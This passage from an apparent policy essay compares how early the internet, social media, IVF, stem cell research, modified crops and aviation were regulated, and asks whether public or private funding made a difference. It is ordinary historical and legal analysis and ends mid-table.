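Congress passed Section 230, one of the most important American internet laws, in response to a lawsuit against a private company. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service owned by IBM and Sears, could be liable for a defamatory message a user posted, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, CompuServe, a rival that did not review messages in advance, had escaped liability in a similar case. Together, the decisions gave companies a reason not to moderate. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed Section 230 to remove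 that reason, and it became law in February 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims.

The same Act made it a crime to display indecent material online where children could see it. This was a level 3 measure, passed less than a year after the NSF's backbone closed, so Congress did try to regulate early. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in June 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The government had pointed out that the Court allowed tighter control of radio and television, but the justices replied that broadcasters used scarce frequencies and had a long history of government supervision, and that neither was true of the internet.

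*Reno* fits poorly with the idea that public money leads to strong governance. American radio and television stations have been mostly privately funded, yet they have needed federal licences since the 1920s. The internet was developed with public money, and the lack of earlier regulation became a legal reason to allow less of it later. The case also shows what the government gave up when it stopped sponsoring a backbone in 1995. As a sponsor it could ban all advertising on the network, but a law imposing the same ban would almost certainly have been struck down under the First Amendment.

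Five days after the ruling, the Clinton White House published its policy for online commerce. It acknowledged that government had helped to finance the early internet, but credited the internet's expansion mainly to business and concluded that "the private sector must continue to lead". President Clinton directed federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, described the policy as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter. Officials knew that government had helped to pay for the internet, but did not consider this a reason to supervise it.

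Congress passed two narrower laws in 1998 that did bind companies. One requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The other lets online services avoid liability for their users' copyright infringement only if they remove infringing copies when the owner complains. Both laws reached level 3 within a few years of the internet's opening to the public, and they still impose some of the main federal duties on American platforms.

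The government kept a formal role in one part of the system, the registration of website names. An NSF contractor, Network Solutions, had a monopoly on registering the most popular ones. Kesan and Shah note that a buyer paid $3.9 million for the company in 1995 and that its market value later reached $21 billion, largely because of the fees its monopoly allowed it to charge. In 1998 NSF ended its direct role in running the internet, and the Commerce Department signed an agreement for a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to oversee registration. The department kept a supervisory contract with ICANN until 2016.

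### What people foresaw

One excuse for the light rules of the 1990s is the Collingridge dilemma, since nobody knew what the internet would become. Economists were cautious about whether it would work as a business. Greenstein (2000), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, writes that events surpassed the forecasts of even the most optimistic NSF managers. He attributes this partly to luck, because the NSF opened the network to business just as the World Wide Web appeared.

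But officials and researchers did foresee some of the problems. In 1994 a National Research Council committee that included several of the internet's inventors published *Realizing the Information Future*. RAND's study of earlier technologies, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), calls it a blueprint for the internet's evolution and notes that it discussed ethics, pricing, intellectual property and regulation. The committee warned that tying access to the ability to pay would be "inherently exclusionary" (quoted in Elon University's collection of early predictions). It preferred flat fees for the time being so that people would experiment, and American internet providers did move to flat monthly fees within a few years. Companies found these profitable, so the committee's advice may have had little influence on the change.

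Security is the clearest case of a known problem that the government left alone. The White House science office wrote in 1987, and again in 1989, that protecting the planned national research network would take significant effort. In 1991 a senior NSF official called security "a big concern and growing bigger every day". Kesan and Shah conclude that the government never seriously dealt with it during the backbone's lifetime. The main step was a centre that collected and circulated reports of security failures. Kesan and Shah write that federal agencies could have paid for, among other things, a way of verifying who had sent an e-mail or protections in the lower layers of the network. In February 2000 attackers put several of the largest commercial websites out of service by flooding them with traffic.

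Kesan and Shah argue that the government could have acted, not that it should have, and stronger protections might have slowed the network or made it harder to adapt. Still, the dilemma does not fit this case well, because the government had both knowledge and control between 1987 and 1993. It had received several warnings and was paying for a redesign of the backbone.

Even an explicit order from Congress had little effect. A 1991 Act required the national research network to protect copyright and, where feasible, to charge users for copyrighted works. In their May 1992 plan, the agencies said they would use whatever accounting technology became available but would not develop any for the purpose. At a 1993 workshop, an official from the federal standards agency argued that the requirement was unrealistic and that the duty should fall on content suppliers, not network operators. Copyright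 nevertheless got more attention than privacy or security. Kesan and Shah explain this with public choice theory, which applies economics to politics and predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will out-organise a large public. The events of 1998 support this explanation, since copyright owners got a procedure for removing material, while people whose privacy a website had invaded got one only if they were under 13.

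### Social networks arrive

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and took its first large outside investment, $500,000, from the financier Peter Thiel that summer. YouTube opened in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. Facebook admitted anyone aged 13 or over with an e-mail address in September 2006, a reasonable date for first use by the general public. Under the five-year rule, a law counts as early if it was in force by September 2011.

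Some older laws already applied to American platforms, including 1998 rules on children's data and copyright. A general ban on deceptive business practices also allowed the Federal Trade Commission to act when Facebook broke its privacy promises. A settlement announced in November 2011 required the company to undergo privacy audits for 20 years, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the terms. European governments also started with light rules. A 2000 directive shielded companies from liability for users' posts unless they knew the material was illegal.

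Laws written for social media came much later. Australia passed a narrow one in 2015, giving a commissioner power to order large platforms to remove cyberbullying aimed at children. Broader laws followed, and the table shows how long after September 2006 each one came.

| Law | Passed | Main duties began | Full years after 2006 opening | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act | 2017 | January 2018 | 11 | Remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint |
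| European Union, Digital Services Act | 2022 | August 2023, for the largest platforms | 16 | Assess and reduce the risks their services create, and submit to audits |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | 2023 | March 2025 | 18 | Protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content |
| Australia, minimum age law | 2024 | December 2025 | 19 | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts |
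| United States, Take It Down Act | 2025 | May 2026 | 19 | Remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a request |

All of these are level 3 measures that came at least six years late. Germany first tried a voluntary agreement, in which Facebook, Google and Twitter promised in 2015 to review most complaints about illegal hate speech within a day. In 2017 the justice ministry published test results showing that Facebook had deleted 39 percent of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported and Twitter had deleted 1 percent. The government then introduced its bill. The European Union's Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million on X, formerly Twitter, in December 2025.

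The German and European laws also show that a government can regulate a technology it neither paid for nor hosts. Nearly all the large platforms were American or Chinese. Foreign ownership may have made legislation easier in Europe, because fewer local jobs and investors depended on the platforms.

### The United States in 2026

In the United States, Section 230 still protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, though Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms responsible for reducing certain harms to minors, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Take It Down Act is unusual in requiring every platform to remove content, though it covers only intimate images shared without consent. Many states have passed laws on children's accounts, but federal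 courts have blocked several under the First Amendment.

Congress has only once threatened to shut a large platform out of the country. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell its American business or lose access to app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The source of the money mattered because lawmakers were worried about who controlled the company, but their concern was the owner's nationality rather than whether the funding was public or private.

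Lawsuits have recently moved faster than legislation. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, Facebook's parent company, and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Both companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles claim relied on negligence law, which is much older than the internet and also applies to makers of ordinary products such as lawnmowers. Section 230 did not block the claim because it concerned features that the companies had built, such as endless feeds, rather than the content of users' posts. If higher courts accept this distinction, thousands of similar claims could put more pressure on product design than any American statute has.

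### Did public design keep the state's levers usable?

Some evidence supports Kim's view that the internet's public foundations preserved the state's influence. Greenstein notes that every version of the Unix operating system could use the internet's protocols because the Defense Department had required it, which made the internet's move into commerce much easier. The Commerce Department also had some influence over ICANN through their contract. In 2005, after complaints from religious conservatives, the department asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011.

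Other attempts to use these levers failed. From 1990 the government told federal agencies to buy equipment that followed a rival set of international protocols, but it gave up in 1995 because nearly everyone preferred the protocols the Defense Department had funded. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that maintains those protocols, once refused an American request to change them so that officials with legal authority could intercept communications. Vermeer cites the refusal as a cost of leaving the design to private bodies. The government had previously funded the task force but withdrew its money as part of the privatisation.

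In 2005 the US government extended its wiretapping rules to the internet through ordinary regulation, when the Federal Communications Commission applied a 1994 law on telephone companies to broadband providers. Americans had built their telephone network mostly with private money, so the power to impose these rules did not depend on the government having designed the network. Vermeer makes the related point that the government has controlled the internet mainly through its physical equipment. Apart from its export controls on encryption, it made little attempt to control the software.

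Kim's argument also concerns the protocols that move data, while most complaints about social media concern the services built on them. Public protocols carry a video to a teenager's phone, but they don't affect which video the company chooses to show next. A government that had kept full control of the protocols would still have needed a new law to change that choice.

The competing explanation is that the policy chosen when the technology went on sale mattered more than who had paid for the invention. CompuServe and Prodigy are a fairly good test. Private companies had built both services with their own money, and by 1996 they were competing with internet providers that used publicly funded technology. The services did much the same thing, and Section 230, enacted that year, applied the same rules to all of them regardless of who had funded the original technology.

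Policy at commercialisation does not fully explain the light regulation. The First Amendment would have limited any Congress, and the early internet did not frighten people as nuclear reactors did. Legislators in the mid-1990s also trusted markets more than their predecessors did in 1954. Light regulation may have been the right choice at first. Vermeer suggests that the early internet might be a best case for governance led by the private sector, and Greenstein credits the handover with producing thousands of small providers that reached nearly the whole country. Those successes probably made politicians less willing to revisit the rules after social media changed what the rules applied to.

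American social networks were lightly regulated largely because they inherited laws that Congress had written for online services ten years earlier, so the internet and social media should not count as independent cases when comparing public and private funding. Their similar treatment is good evidence that initial public funding does not guarantee strong oversight, but weaker evidence of how social media would have been regulated without those laws.

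### Public money inside private platforms

The distinction between public and private funding is less clear than the comparison suggests. By Kahin's figures, companies were already paying for most of the "public" backbone in 1990. Google, which has owned YouTube since 2006, had early government help. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed its method of ranking web pages as graduate students at Stanford, on a digital library project with NSF support. Stanford's patent on the method acknowledges the grant and certain government rights in the invention. The blog Free Market Alternative (2016) reports that Greenstein's later book stresses the NSF's part in Google's rise but adds that the agency did not intend to build particular businesses.

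Those rights let the government use the invention, but not control how Google ranks results or what it does with people's searches. The grant conditions on the Stanford project ended when the students started a company. Similarly, the federal rules on human subjects did not cover Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions. Reclassifying Google as publicly funded would therefore not help a forecaster predict its regulation.

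Self-driving cars also have roots in public funding, but they were regulated more strictly. Haddad's *Funding the future* traces Google's project to a driverless vehicle race sponsored by the Defense Department's research agency. A Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun won in 2005, and Page later recruited its members. The project became Waymo, which needed permits from California before it could carry paying passengers without a driver. That requirement had little to do with the public prize money. California already licensed drivers and passenger carriers, and its regulators could adapt those powers to driverless cars.

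## What happens when countries govern the same privately funded technology differently?

Waymo needed permits because of laws that California already had. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, offers a rough test of how much a country's laws matter, because its funding was similar in Britain and the United States. Private donors paid for much of the research that led to the first birth, in England in 1978, and clinics in both countries grew largely on patients' fees. Since 1991 Britain has required every clinic to have a licence from a national authority, which the United States has never done.

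### Britain: a refusal, then a licence

In February 1971 Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), the main public funder of British medical research, for long-term support. They had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory two years earlier. The MRC refused on ethical grounds. According to *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), the referees and the MRC's clinical board feared fatal abnormalities, wanted experiments on primates first and thought infertility much less urgent than population growth. In *Robert Edwards* (2011), Martin Johnson adds that British gynaecologists hardly regarded infertility as a medical problem, so the MRC saw the work as experiments on people rather than experimental treatment.

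Private money kept the project going. Lillian Lincoln Howell, a Californian heiress, gave at least $95,000 between 1969 and 1978, according to *IVF*, a history of the women who helped to develop the technique. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, had endowed Edwards's post at Cambridge. Public money still helped, since Steptoe was a consultant in the National Health Service (NHS) and the pair worked in a small hospital near Oldham, but the research budget was private.

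The MRC gave up its control over the work when it refused the grant. It had first invited Edwards and Steptoe to join its new research centre at Northwick Park Hospital, where it would have funded them directly, but they preferred a grant at Cambridge, for which they had to compete. The MRC could have insisted on the primate experiments under either arrangement. Without funding the work, it could not enforce its objections, and the pair began placing embryos in patients in December 1971. No British regulations covered the procedure.

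The MRC changed its mind after two healthy births, and by 1984 it was paying for embryo research at Cambridge. By then the government had appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* quotes the committee's terms of reference, which covered "recent and potential developments", so ministers also wanted advice on techniques that did not yet exist. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. In July 1984 the committee recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

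Many members of Parliament wanted to go much further. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill to ban all creation and use of human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. In February 1985 the Commons backed it at second reading by 238 votes to 66. The bill failed only because its opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time, as the embryologist Peter Braude, who was briefing them, recalled in Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*

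The threat of a ban made British scientists want regulation. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reports that a Medical Research Council (MRC) memo from late 1984 proposed "voluntary interim licensing arrangements" after hostile speeches in the House of Lords. The minister responsible was reportedly also considering asking for self-regulation. In March 1985 the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which visited clinics and laboratories and granted or refused licences (AIM25 archive catalogue, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*). The MRC funded the authority from its public grant, and the first year cost £82,000 (Hansard, 1986).

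This was a level 2 measure because the authority had no legal power. But it went beyond a funding condition because it covered private clinics that had never had an MRC grant. The MRC contributed by organising the profession, which it could do even for people it did not fund.

Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* after a consultation, a White Paper and four more years of lobbying. Section 3 bars anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body "except in pursuance of a licence", and no licence can allow research beyond 14 days. The Act came fully into force in August 1991. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, and it inspects clinics before granting or renewing one, as HFEA's *How we regulate* explains.

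Britain therefore reached level 4, but thirteen years after the first birth. The Warnock inquiry counts as early under the five-year rule, but the voluntary licences missed the cutoff by less than two years. Braude notes that Parliament expected the NHS to pay for most IVF, which has not happened. This did not loosen the rules, because a statute imposes the duty to hold a licence. American laboratories can avoid the NIH Guidelines by giving up NIH money.

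### The United States: a funding rule that nobody could satisfy

American officials studied IVF before the British did. Since 1975, federal rules had required an ethics board to review any IVF research before the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could fund it. The department convened the board in September 1978, under pressure from Congress after the first IVF baby was born in England. The board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than two thousand documents from the public, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). Its 1979 report was the first to propose the 14-day limit, five years before Britain's Warnock report.

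The board concluded unanimously that federal money could ethically support IVF research to treat infertility, and it saw funding as a step toward federal legislation. Fox and Ziegler (2025), in *The New Abortion*, use the department's files to trace what happened next. Joseph Califano, the secretary, delayed publishing the report, and his successor, Patricia Harris, ignored it. According to an internal memo to Harris, acting on the report could help hundreds of thousands of couples and lead to rules that would protect women and their children, but it would also bring "public protest" and a hostile reaction in Congress. Harris neither approved the funding nor reappointed the board.

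The 1975 rule stayed in force, however, so every grant for IVF research needed approval from a board that no longer existed. Congress removed the requirement only in 1993. The Clinton administration then planned to fund some embryo research, but Congress responded with the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which it has attached to the annual NIH funding bill since the mid-1990s. The amendment bars federal money, but not private money, for research in which scientists create, destroy or endanger human embryos.

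The NIH had governed recombinant DNA through conditions on its grants, but it had no IVF grants to attach conditions to. Because private clinics did IVF research without federal funding, the federal rules on human subjects did not automatically cover it either. The 14-day limit never became binding on American laboratories that had no federal money, although Matthews and colleagues think that scientists everywhere have so far respected it. Respecting it required little restraint until 2016, when two teams first kept embryos developing for almost 14 days.

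Patients' fees, meanwhile, funded the growth of clinics. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, and by 2025 IVF led to more than 85,000 births a year. A cycle costs between $15,000 and $30,000, and about seven in ten Americans have no insurance that helps pay for it. The main federal law written for IVF, the Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992, requires clinics to report their procedures and outcomes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention so that patients can compare them. The law covers every clinic, which puts it at level 3, but it doesn't give any official the power to close a bad one.

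Federal grants could have closed much of the gap in how research was governed, but little of the gap in treatment. They would probably have produced consent rules and safety data for university hospitals in the early 1980s, and other clinics might have adopted the rules, as firms seem to have done with the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. But a clinic that relied on fees and did no funded research would still have been free to ignore them.

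### Was it abortion politics?

The usual explanation for light American regulation is the controversy over abortion. The Supreme Court had legalised abortion nationally in 1973, in *Roe v. Wade*, and discarding embryos after IVF raised the same moral question. The evidence for this explanation is good, at least for funding. Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, claimed to have gathered more than 12,000 letters and 40,000 signatures against federal money for IVF research, and the memo to Harris cited the abortion controversy as a reason for caution.

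But Britain had strong opposition too. Speakers in the Lords called embryo research murder "in a moral sense", and a bill to ban the research won its first big vote by more than three to one. Moral opposition to embryo research alone therefore doesn't explain why a country would leave IVF unregulated. Fox and Ziegler add that Americans have regulated abortion heavily for decades, so a dispute over embryos can lead to extensive regulation.

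Fox and Ziegler explain the difference by what each side of the abortion debate stood to lose. Anti-abortion leaders had trouble attacking a treatment that produces babies, and worried that doing so would weaken their campaign against *Roe*. Supporters of abortion rights feared that rules for IVF could become precedents for restricting abortion. Both sides could accept a gap in the law. The argument is based on the two movements' archives, and it explains the long-lasting gap better than polarisation alone does.

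Refusing federal money also suited this stalemate because it let politicians satisfy opponents of IVF research without denying infertile couples treatment. Those opponents argued that taxpayers should not have to support what they thought wrong. Congress had barred the Medicaid health programme from paying for abortions in 1976 partly on the same argument.

Abortion politics thus helps to explain both the missing grants and the missing law, and the missing grants explain why federal ethics rules did not reach most embryo research. British researchers accepted licensing to avoid a criminal ban. American clinics had little to gain from a regulator, because they already did without federal money and faced no bill that came as close to passing as Powell's.

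Britain's route to a statute was not inevitable. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that Powell's challenge to scientists to show what embryo research was good for spurred work on testing embryos for genetic disease. A London team announced the first pregnancies after such testing five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990. Johnson and Braude were both campaigners on the winning side and may overrate their own part in it, but both their accounts describe luck and timing as well as institutions.

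The Australian state of Victoria legislated much faster. Its first IVF baby was born in June 1980, and a state inquiry began in 1982. Johnson's *A short history of IVF* reports that when the government asked a Melbourne team to stop using donated eggs until the inquiry had reported, the team moved the work from a state hospital to a private one. The government then lost the control it had as the hospital's owner. It pressed the inquiry to finish, and in 1984 Parliament restricted IVF to married couples and limited embryo research. Some leading scientists then left the state. Johnson thinks the haste left too little time to educate legislators, so legislating early did not obviously produce better law.

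### What the FDA can reach

*Oversight of IVF in the US*, published by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), calls IVF "one of the most heavily regulated procedures in all American medicine". ASRM has an interest in saying so, since it represents fertility specialists and opposes many proposed restrictions, but the rules it lists are real. The FDA approves the drugs and devices that clinics use, requires screening of egg and sperm donors, inspects clinics that handle donated tissue and can shut them down. Federal standards cover laboratory tests on patients, and states license the doctors. These rules apply regardless of who pays for the treatment.

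In 2001 the FDA went further and claimed authority over a technique that some clinics had been using, which required them to get its permission for a trial. The clinics had been injecting material from a young donor's egg into an older woman's eggs, hoping to improve her chances of having a baby. Gleicher (2018), in *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences*, complains that the cost of compliance immediately put the research out of clinics' reach. He runs a fertility centre and believes that local ethics committees had supervised early IVF well enough.

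Congress turned this control into a ban in December 2015, when it forbade the FDA to spend money reviewing applications for trials that would modify embryos in ways future generations could inherit. No such trial can start without the FDA's review. Congress had again used its power over public money, but this time it restricted the regulator's spending, which stopped privately funded trials as well.

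| Privately funded activity | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| IVF treatment | HFEA licence and inspections | State medical licences; federal duty to report success rates |
| Use of donated eggs or sperm | HFEA licence | FDA donor screening and inspections |
| Research on embryos | HFEA licence; 14-day limit | No federal licence; some states ban it |
| Replacing faulty mitochondria, the cell's energy producers, with a donor's | HFEA permission, case by case | No trials possible, because the FDA may not review them |

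The United States is the stricter country in the last row. A New York team that tried the technique transferred the embryo in Mexico, and the FDA still ordered the team to stop. The remaining gap in American regulation is in ordinary fertility treatment. Fox and Ziegler note that no authority meaningfully polices a clinic that uses the wrong sperm or implants another couple's embryo, so patients have to rely on lawsuits.

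### Stem cells: where the research went

Embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any tissue. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, from embryos left over after IVF. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment barred federal funding for this step because it destroys the embryo, but the NIH concluded that it could still fund work on the resulting cell lines, which keep multiplying in the laboratory. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to lines that already existed, only 21 of which proved available. Scientists with private or state funding could still make new lines.

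Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, tested whether this held American science back. They counted 1,847 articles on human embryonic stem cells and compared where the authors worked with the same data for other stem cell research and for RNA interference, a branch of genetics that developed at the same time. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of the articles on embryonic stem cells, 31 percent of those on other stem cells and 34 percent of those on RNA interference. American output lagged at first, then caught up after states began funding the research in 2005. States provided $250 million in 2007 alone.

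Research shifted between American states. Output rose steeply from about 2007 in the five states that funded the work first, and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30 percent of American publications and Massachusetts for 12 percent. Both were already strong in biology, so state funding does not explain all of their lead. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with permissive rules, such as Canada, Britain and Israel.

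*International Stem Cell Collaboration* (Luo, Flynn and colleagues, 2011) found no such effect on partnerships. About 27 percent of American stem cell articles in 2008 had foreign co-authors, close to the 30 percent for all American science. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues counted articles on every kind of stem cell, and most of that work faced no federal limit. Vakili and colleagues isolated the restricted field, so their study is the better test.

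The study's most useful comparison is with countries that restricted the research itself, in most cases by law. Scientists in ten such countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, contributed to 28 percent of other stem cell articles but only 11 percent of those on embryonic stem cells. Limits on federal money had no clear effect on the American share. A government that withholds funding can expect rich states, donors and foreign partners to replace it, at least where the science is attractive, while a legal ban applies to domestic scientists whoever funds them. Publication counts measure the amount of research, not its quality or safety, and classifying the countries required some judgement.

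Universities and states oversaw American work that federal rules did not cover. In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published voluntary guidelines asking each institution to set up a committee to review embryonic stem cell research, and many universities did. California's new stem cell agency attached ethical rules to its grants, and state law required committee review of research funded by others. This amounts to level 2 across most of the country and level 3 in California. When President Obama lifted the 2001 limit in March 2009, the NIH restored federal conditions, including rules on donors' consent. In Britain, the HFEA had from the start required a licence for every project to make new lines, whatever its funding.

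The American arrangement was also unstable. In August 2010 a federal judge ruled that Dickey-Wicker prohibited all federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. The ruling put grants worth $140 million in doubt, while privately funded laboratories carried on. An appeals court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it in 2011.

### Modified crops: private money and early rules

Firms developed most genetically modified crops, though universities made some of the discoveries behind them. Private money did not make governance late in this case, since regulators in both the United States and Europe had rules in place before any of these crops went on sale.

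The American rules grew out of a dispute in which the funder did matter. In 1983 the NIH approved a University of California field test of a modified bacterium meant to protect plants from frost. Opponents sued under the 1969 National Environmental Policy Act, which applies to federal agencies, and in 1984 a court blocked the test. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company developing the same kind of bacterium, needed a permit because the Environmental Protection Agency decided that the product was a pesticide. The agency later fined the company for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. By the time both field tests took place in April 1987, the pesticide law covered the university as well as the company.

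In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It created no new law but divided modified organisms among three agencies according to what the product was, on the principle that how it was made did not matter. The Department of Agriculture handled plants that might become pests, the Environmental Protection Agency handled pesticides, including those produced by plants, and the FDA handled food. Some companies, including Monsanto, wanted federal oversight because they expected it to reassure customers.

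From 1987, developers needed the Department of Agriculture's permission to field-test most modified plants, a level 4 measure. Food safety rules were looser, as the FDA decided in 1992 that most modified foods needed no special approval and invited companies to consult it voluntarily. Calgene, a Californian firm, did so for its slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, which in May 1994 became the first modified whole food to go on sale. The framework came eight years before that sale, though it combined level 2 and level 4 measures.

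Relying on old laws left gaps. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture concluded that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass from Scotts because the company had not used genetic material from a plant pest. Who paid for a crop did not affect whether it was regulated. Scientists at Cornell University and in Hawaii used public money to develop a papaya that resists a destructive virus, and it went through the same three agencies as a company's product before farmers received seeds in 1998.

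The European Community, which became the EU, regulated the method. A 1990 directive required consent before anyone released a modified organism into the environment, and again before anyone sold one. A company applied to one member state, the others could object, and unresolved objections went to a vote at European level. These rules were level 4 for every developer and applied from October 1991, more than four years before modified foods reached European shops in 1996.

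The same procedure later allowed governments to stop approvals. In March 1996 British ministers announced that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. From October 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops or foods, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until stricter rules were in place. The EU adopted those rules, which required labelling and tracing of modified ingredients, in 2001 and 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina that the moratorium had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the products were safe.

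European governments have since gained the right to ban cultivation on their own territory, and farmers in the EU grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The EU also funded safety research, and a 2010 Commission review of 50 projects costing €200 million concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The research did little to change governments' votes, so public research funding had no more direct effect on the law here than it had in genomics.

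### Existing law and the funder

Private funding does not by itself determine how strongly a technology is governed. Britain and the United States governed IVF differently, as did the United States and Europe with genetically modified crops. Governance also differed within the United States, where federal agencies reviewed modified crops years before the first sale but have never licensed IVF clinics, although companies and patients paid for both technologies.

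The main reason seems to be how each technology fit into existing American law. A modified crop is a product that someone plants, sprays or sells, and Congress had already given agencies power over pests, pesticides and food. IVF is a service that a doctor provides, which American law leaves mostly to the states. The FDA gained authority over clinics only where it could treat something in the laboratory as a product, such as donated sperm or a genetically altered egg. Britain had no existing law for embryos either, but its Parliament passed one. A British government with a majority controls most of the parliamentary timetable, while an American bill can fail in committee or in either chamber, as the bills on recombinant DNA and genetic discrimination did.

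The funder matters most in countries where new statutes are hard to pass. In the United States, federal grants often substitute for legislation, so withdrawing them removes much of the oversight of research that does not yet lead to a regulated product. In Britain, the MRC's refusal to fund IVF left a gap only until Parliament filled it. These comparisons cover few countries, and IVF and stem cells share the same moral dispute, so they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be. British funding was also not private throughout, since the MRC returned to the field and paid for the voluntary authority. That may have helped Britain reach a law sooner, but the MRC had refused to fund IVF throughout the 1970s, and Warnock's proposed statutory licence covered clinics whether or not they had public money.

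## Does the pattern survive a count of cases and the rival explanations?

IVF had similar funding in Britain and the United States but very different rules. One pair of countries, though, cannot show how often public money goes with early governance. A count of ten cases is a start. Recombinant DNA, genomics, nuclear power, nanotechnology and the internet had mostly public origins. Modified crops, social media, aviation and IVF (counted once for each country) had mostly private ones. Aviation is unusual because much of the industry wanted the government to regulate it.

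### Aviation: an industry that asked for rules

The Wright brothers paid for the aeroplane they flew in December 1903 with profits from their bicycle business. The first organised rules for American pilots came from a private club, the Aero Club of America, which in 1911 gave licences to five established aviators and then began testing newcomers. According to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*, the requirements included three flights of at least five kilometres, a series of figure-eight turns and a landing within 50 metres of a chosen spot. That June, Connecticut passed a law on registering aircraft and licensing pilots. *Airborne Pioneers*, a history of flying in the state, calls it the world's first aviation law, and other states soon copied it.

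Scheduled passenger flights began in the winter of 1914 on a short route between St. Petersburg and Tampa, Florida (HistoryNet's *World's First Winged Airline*). Federal regulation took another twelve years. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, blames the failure of several earlier bills on "indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness." Manufacturers distrusted one another, and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover. Congress was also still investigating the dismal record of American aircraft production in the First World War.

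In 1925 Congress passed the Kelly Act, which paid private companies to carry the mail by air and drew large investors into the business. The airlines still had no liability insurance and few airports, and the public was sceptical. Federal safety standards seemed likely to help with all three problems. Later that year, a Navy airship crashed in a storm and a Navy seaplane went missing on its way to Hawaii. General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the administration of criminal neglect and was court-martialled for it. President Coolidge, hoping to head off more radical plans, asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead a review. Morrow's board reported in just over a month and recommended a civil aviation bureau in the Department of Commerce.

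Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes the first regulations, issued on 31 December, which required licences for aircraft used in interstate or foreign commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. This licensing requirement is level 4. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers this not quite accurate, given how divided the industry had been, but its leaders eventually pressed for the law.

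Aviation counts as a private case because private money paid for its invention. Yet Downs thinks the Kelly Act made some kind of federal regulation inevitable, which would mean that a public subsidy for deployment helped bring about the rules. Sorting technologies by who paid for their invention hides this.

### Ten cases on one scale

The table below gives the year of the first measure at each governance level. The measures are American, except in the British IVF case. The table leaves out general laws that would have applied to almost any product or service, such as the drug law under which the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin, or the state licences that doctors need. Years in italics mark partial measures, meaning those that came from a private body or a single state, or that dealt with only a small part of what worried people. A dash means there was no separate measure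 at that level.

| Case | Origin funding | First use | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Years from first use to a general binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Public | 1982 | 1974 | 1976 | – | – | No such law |
| Genomics | Public | 1996 | 1989 | *1996* | *1996*, 2008 | *2010* | 12 |
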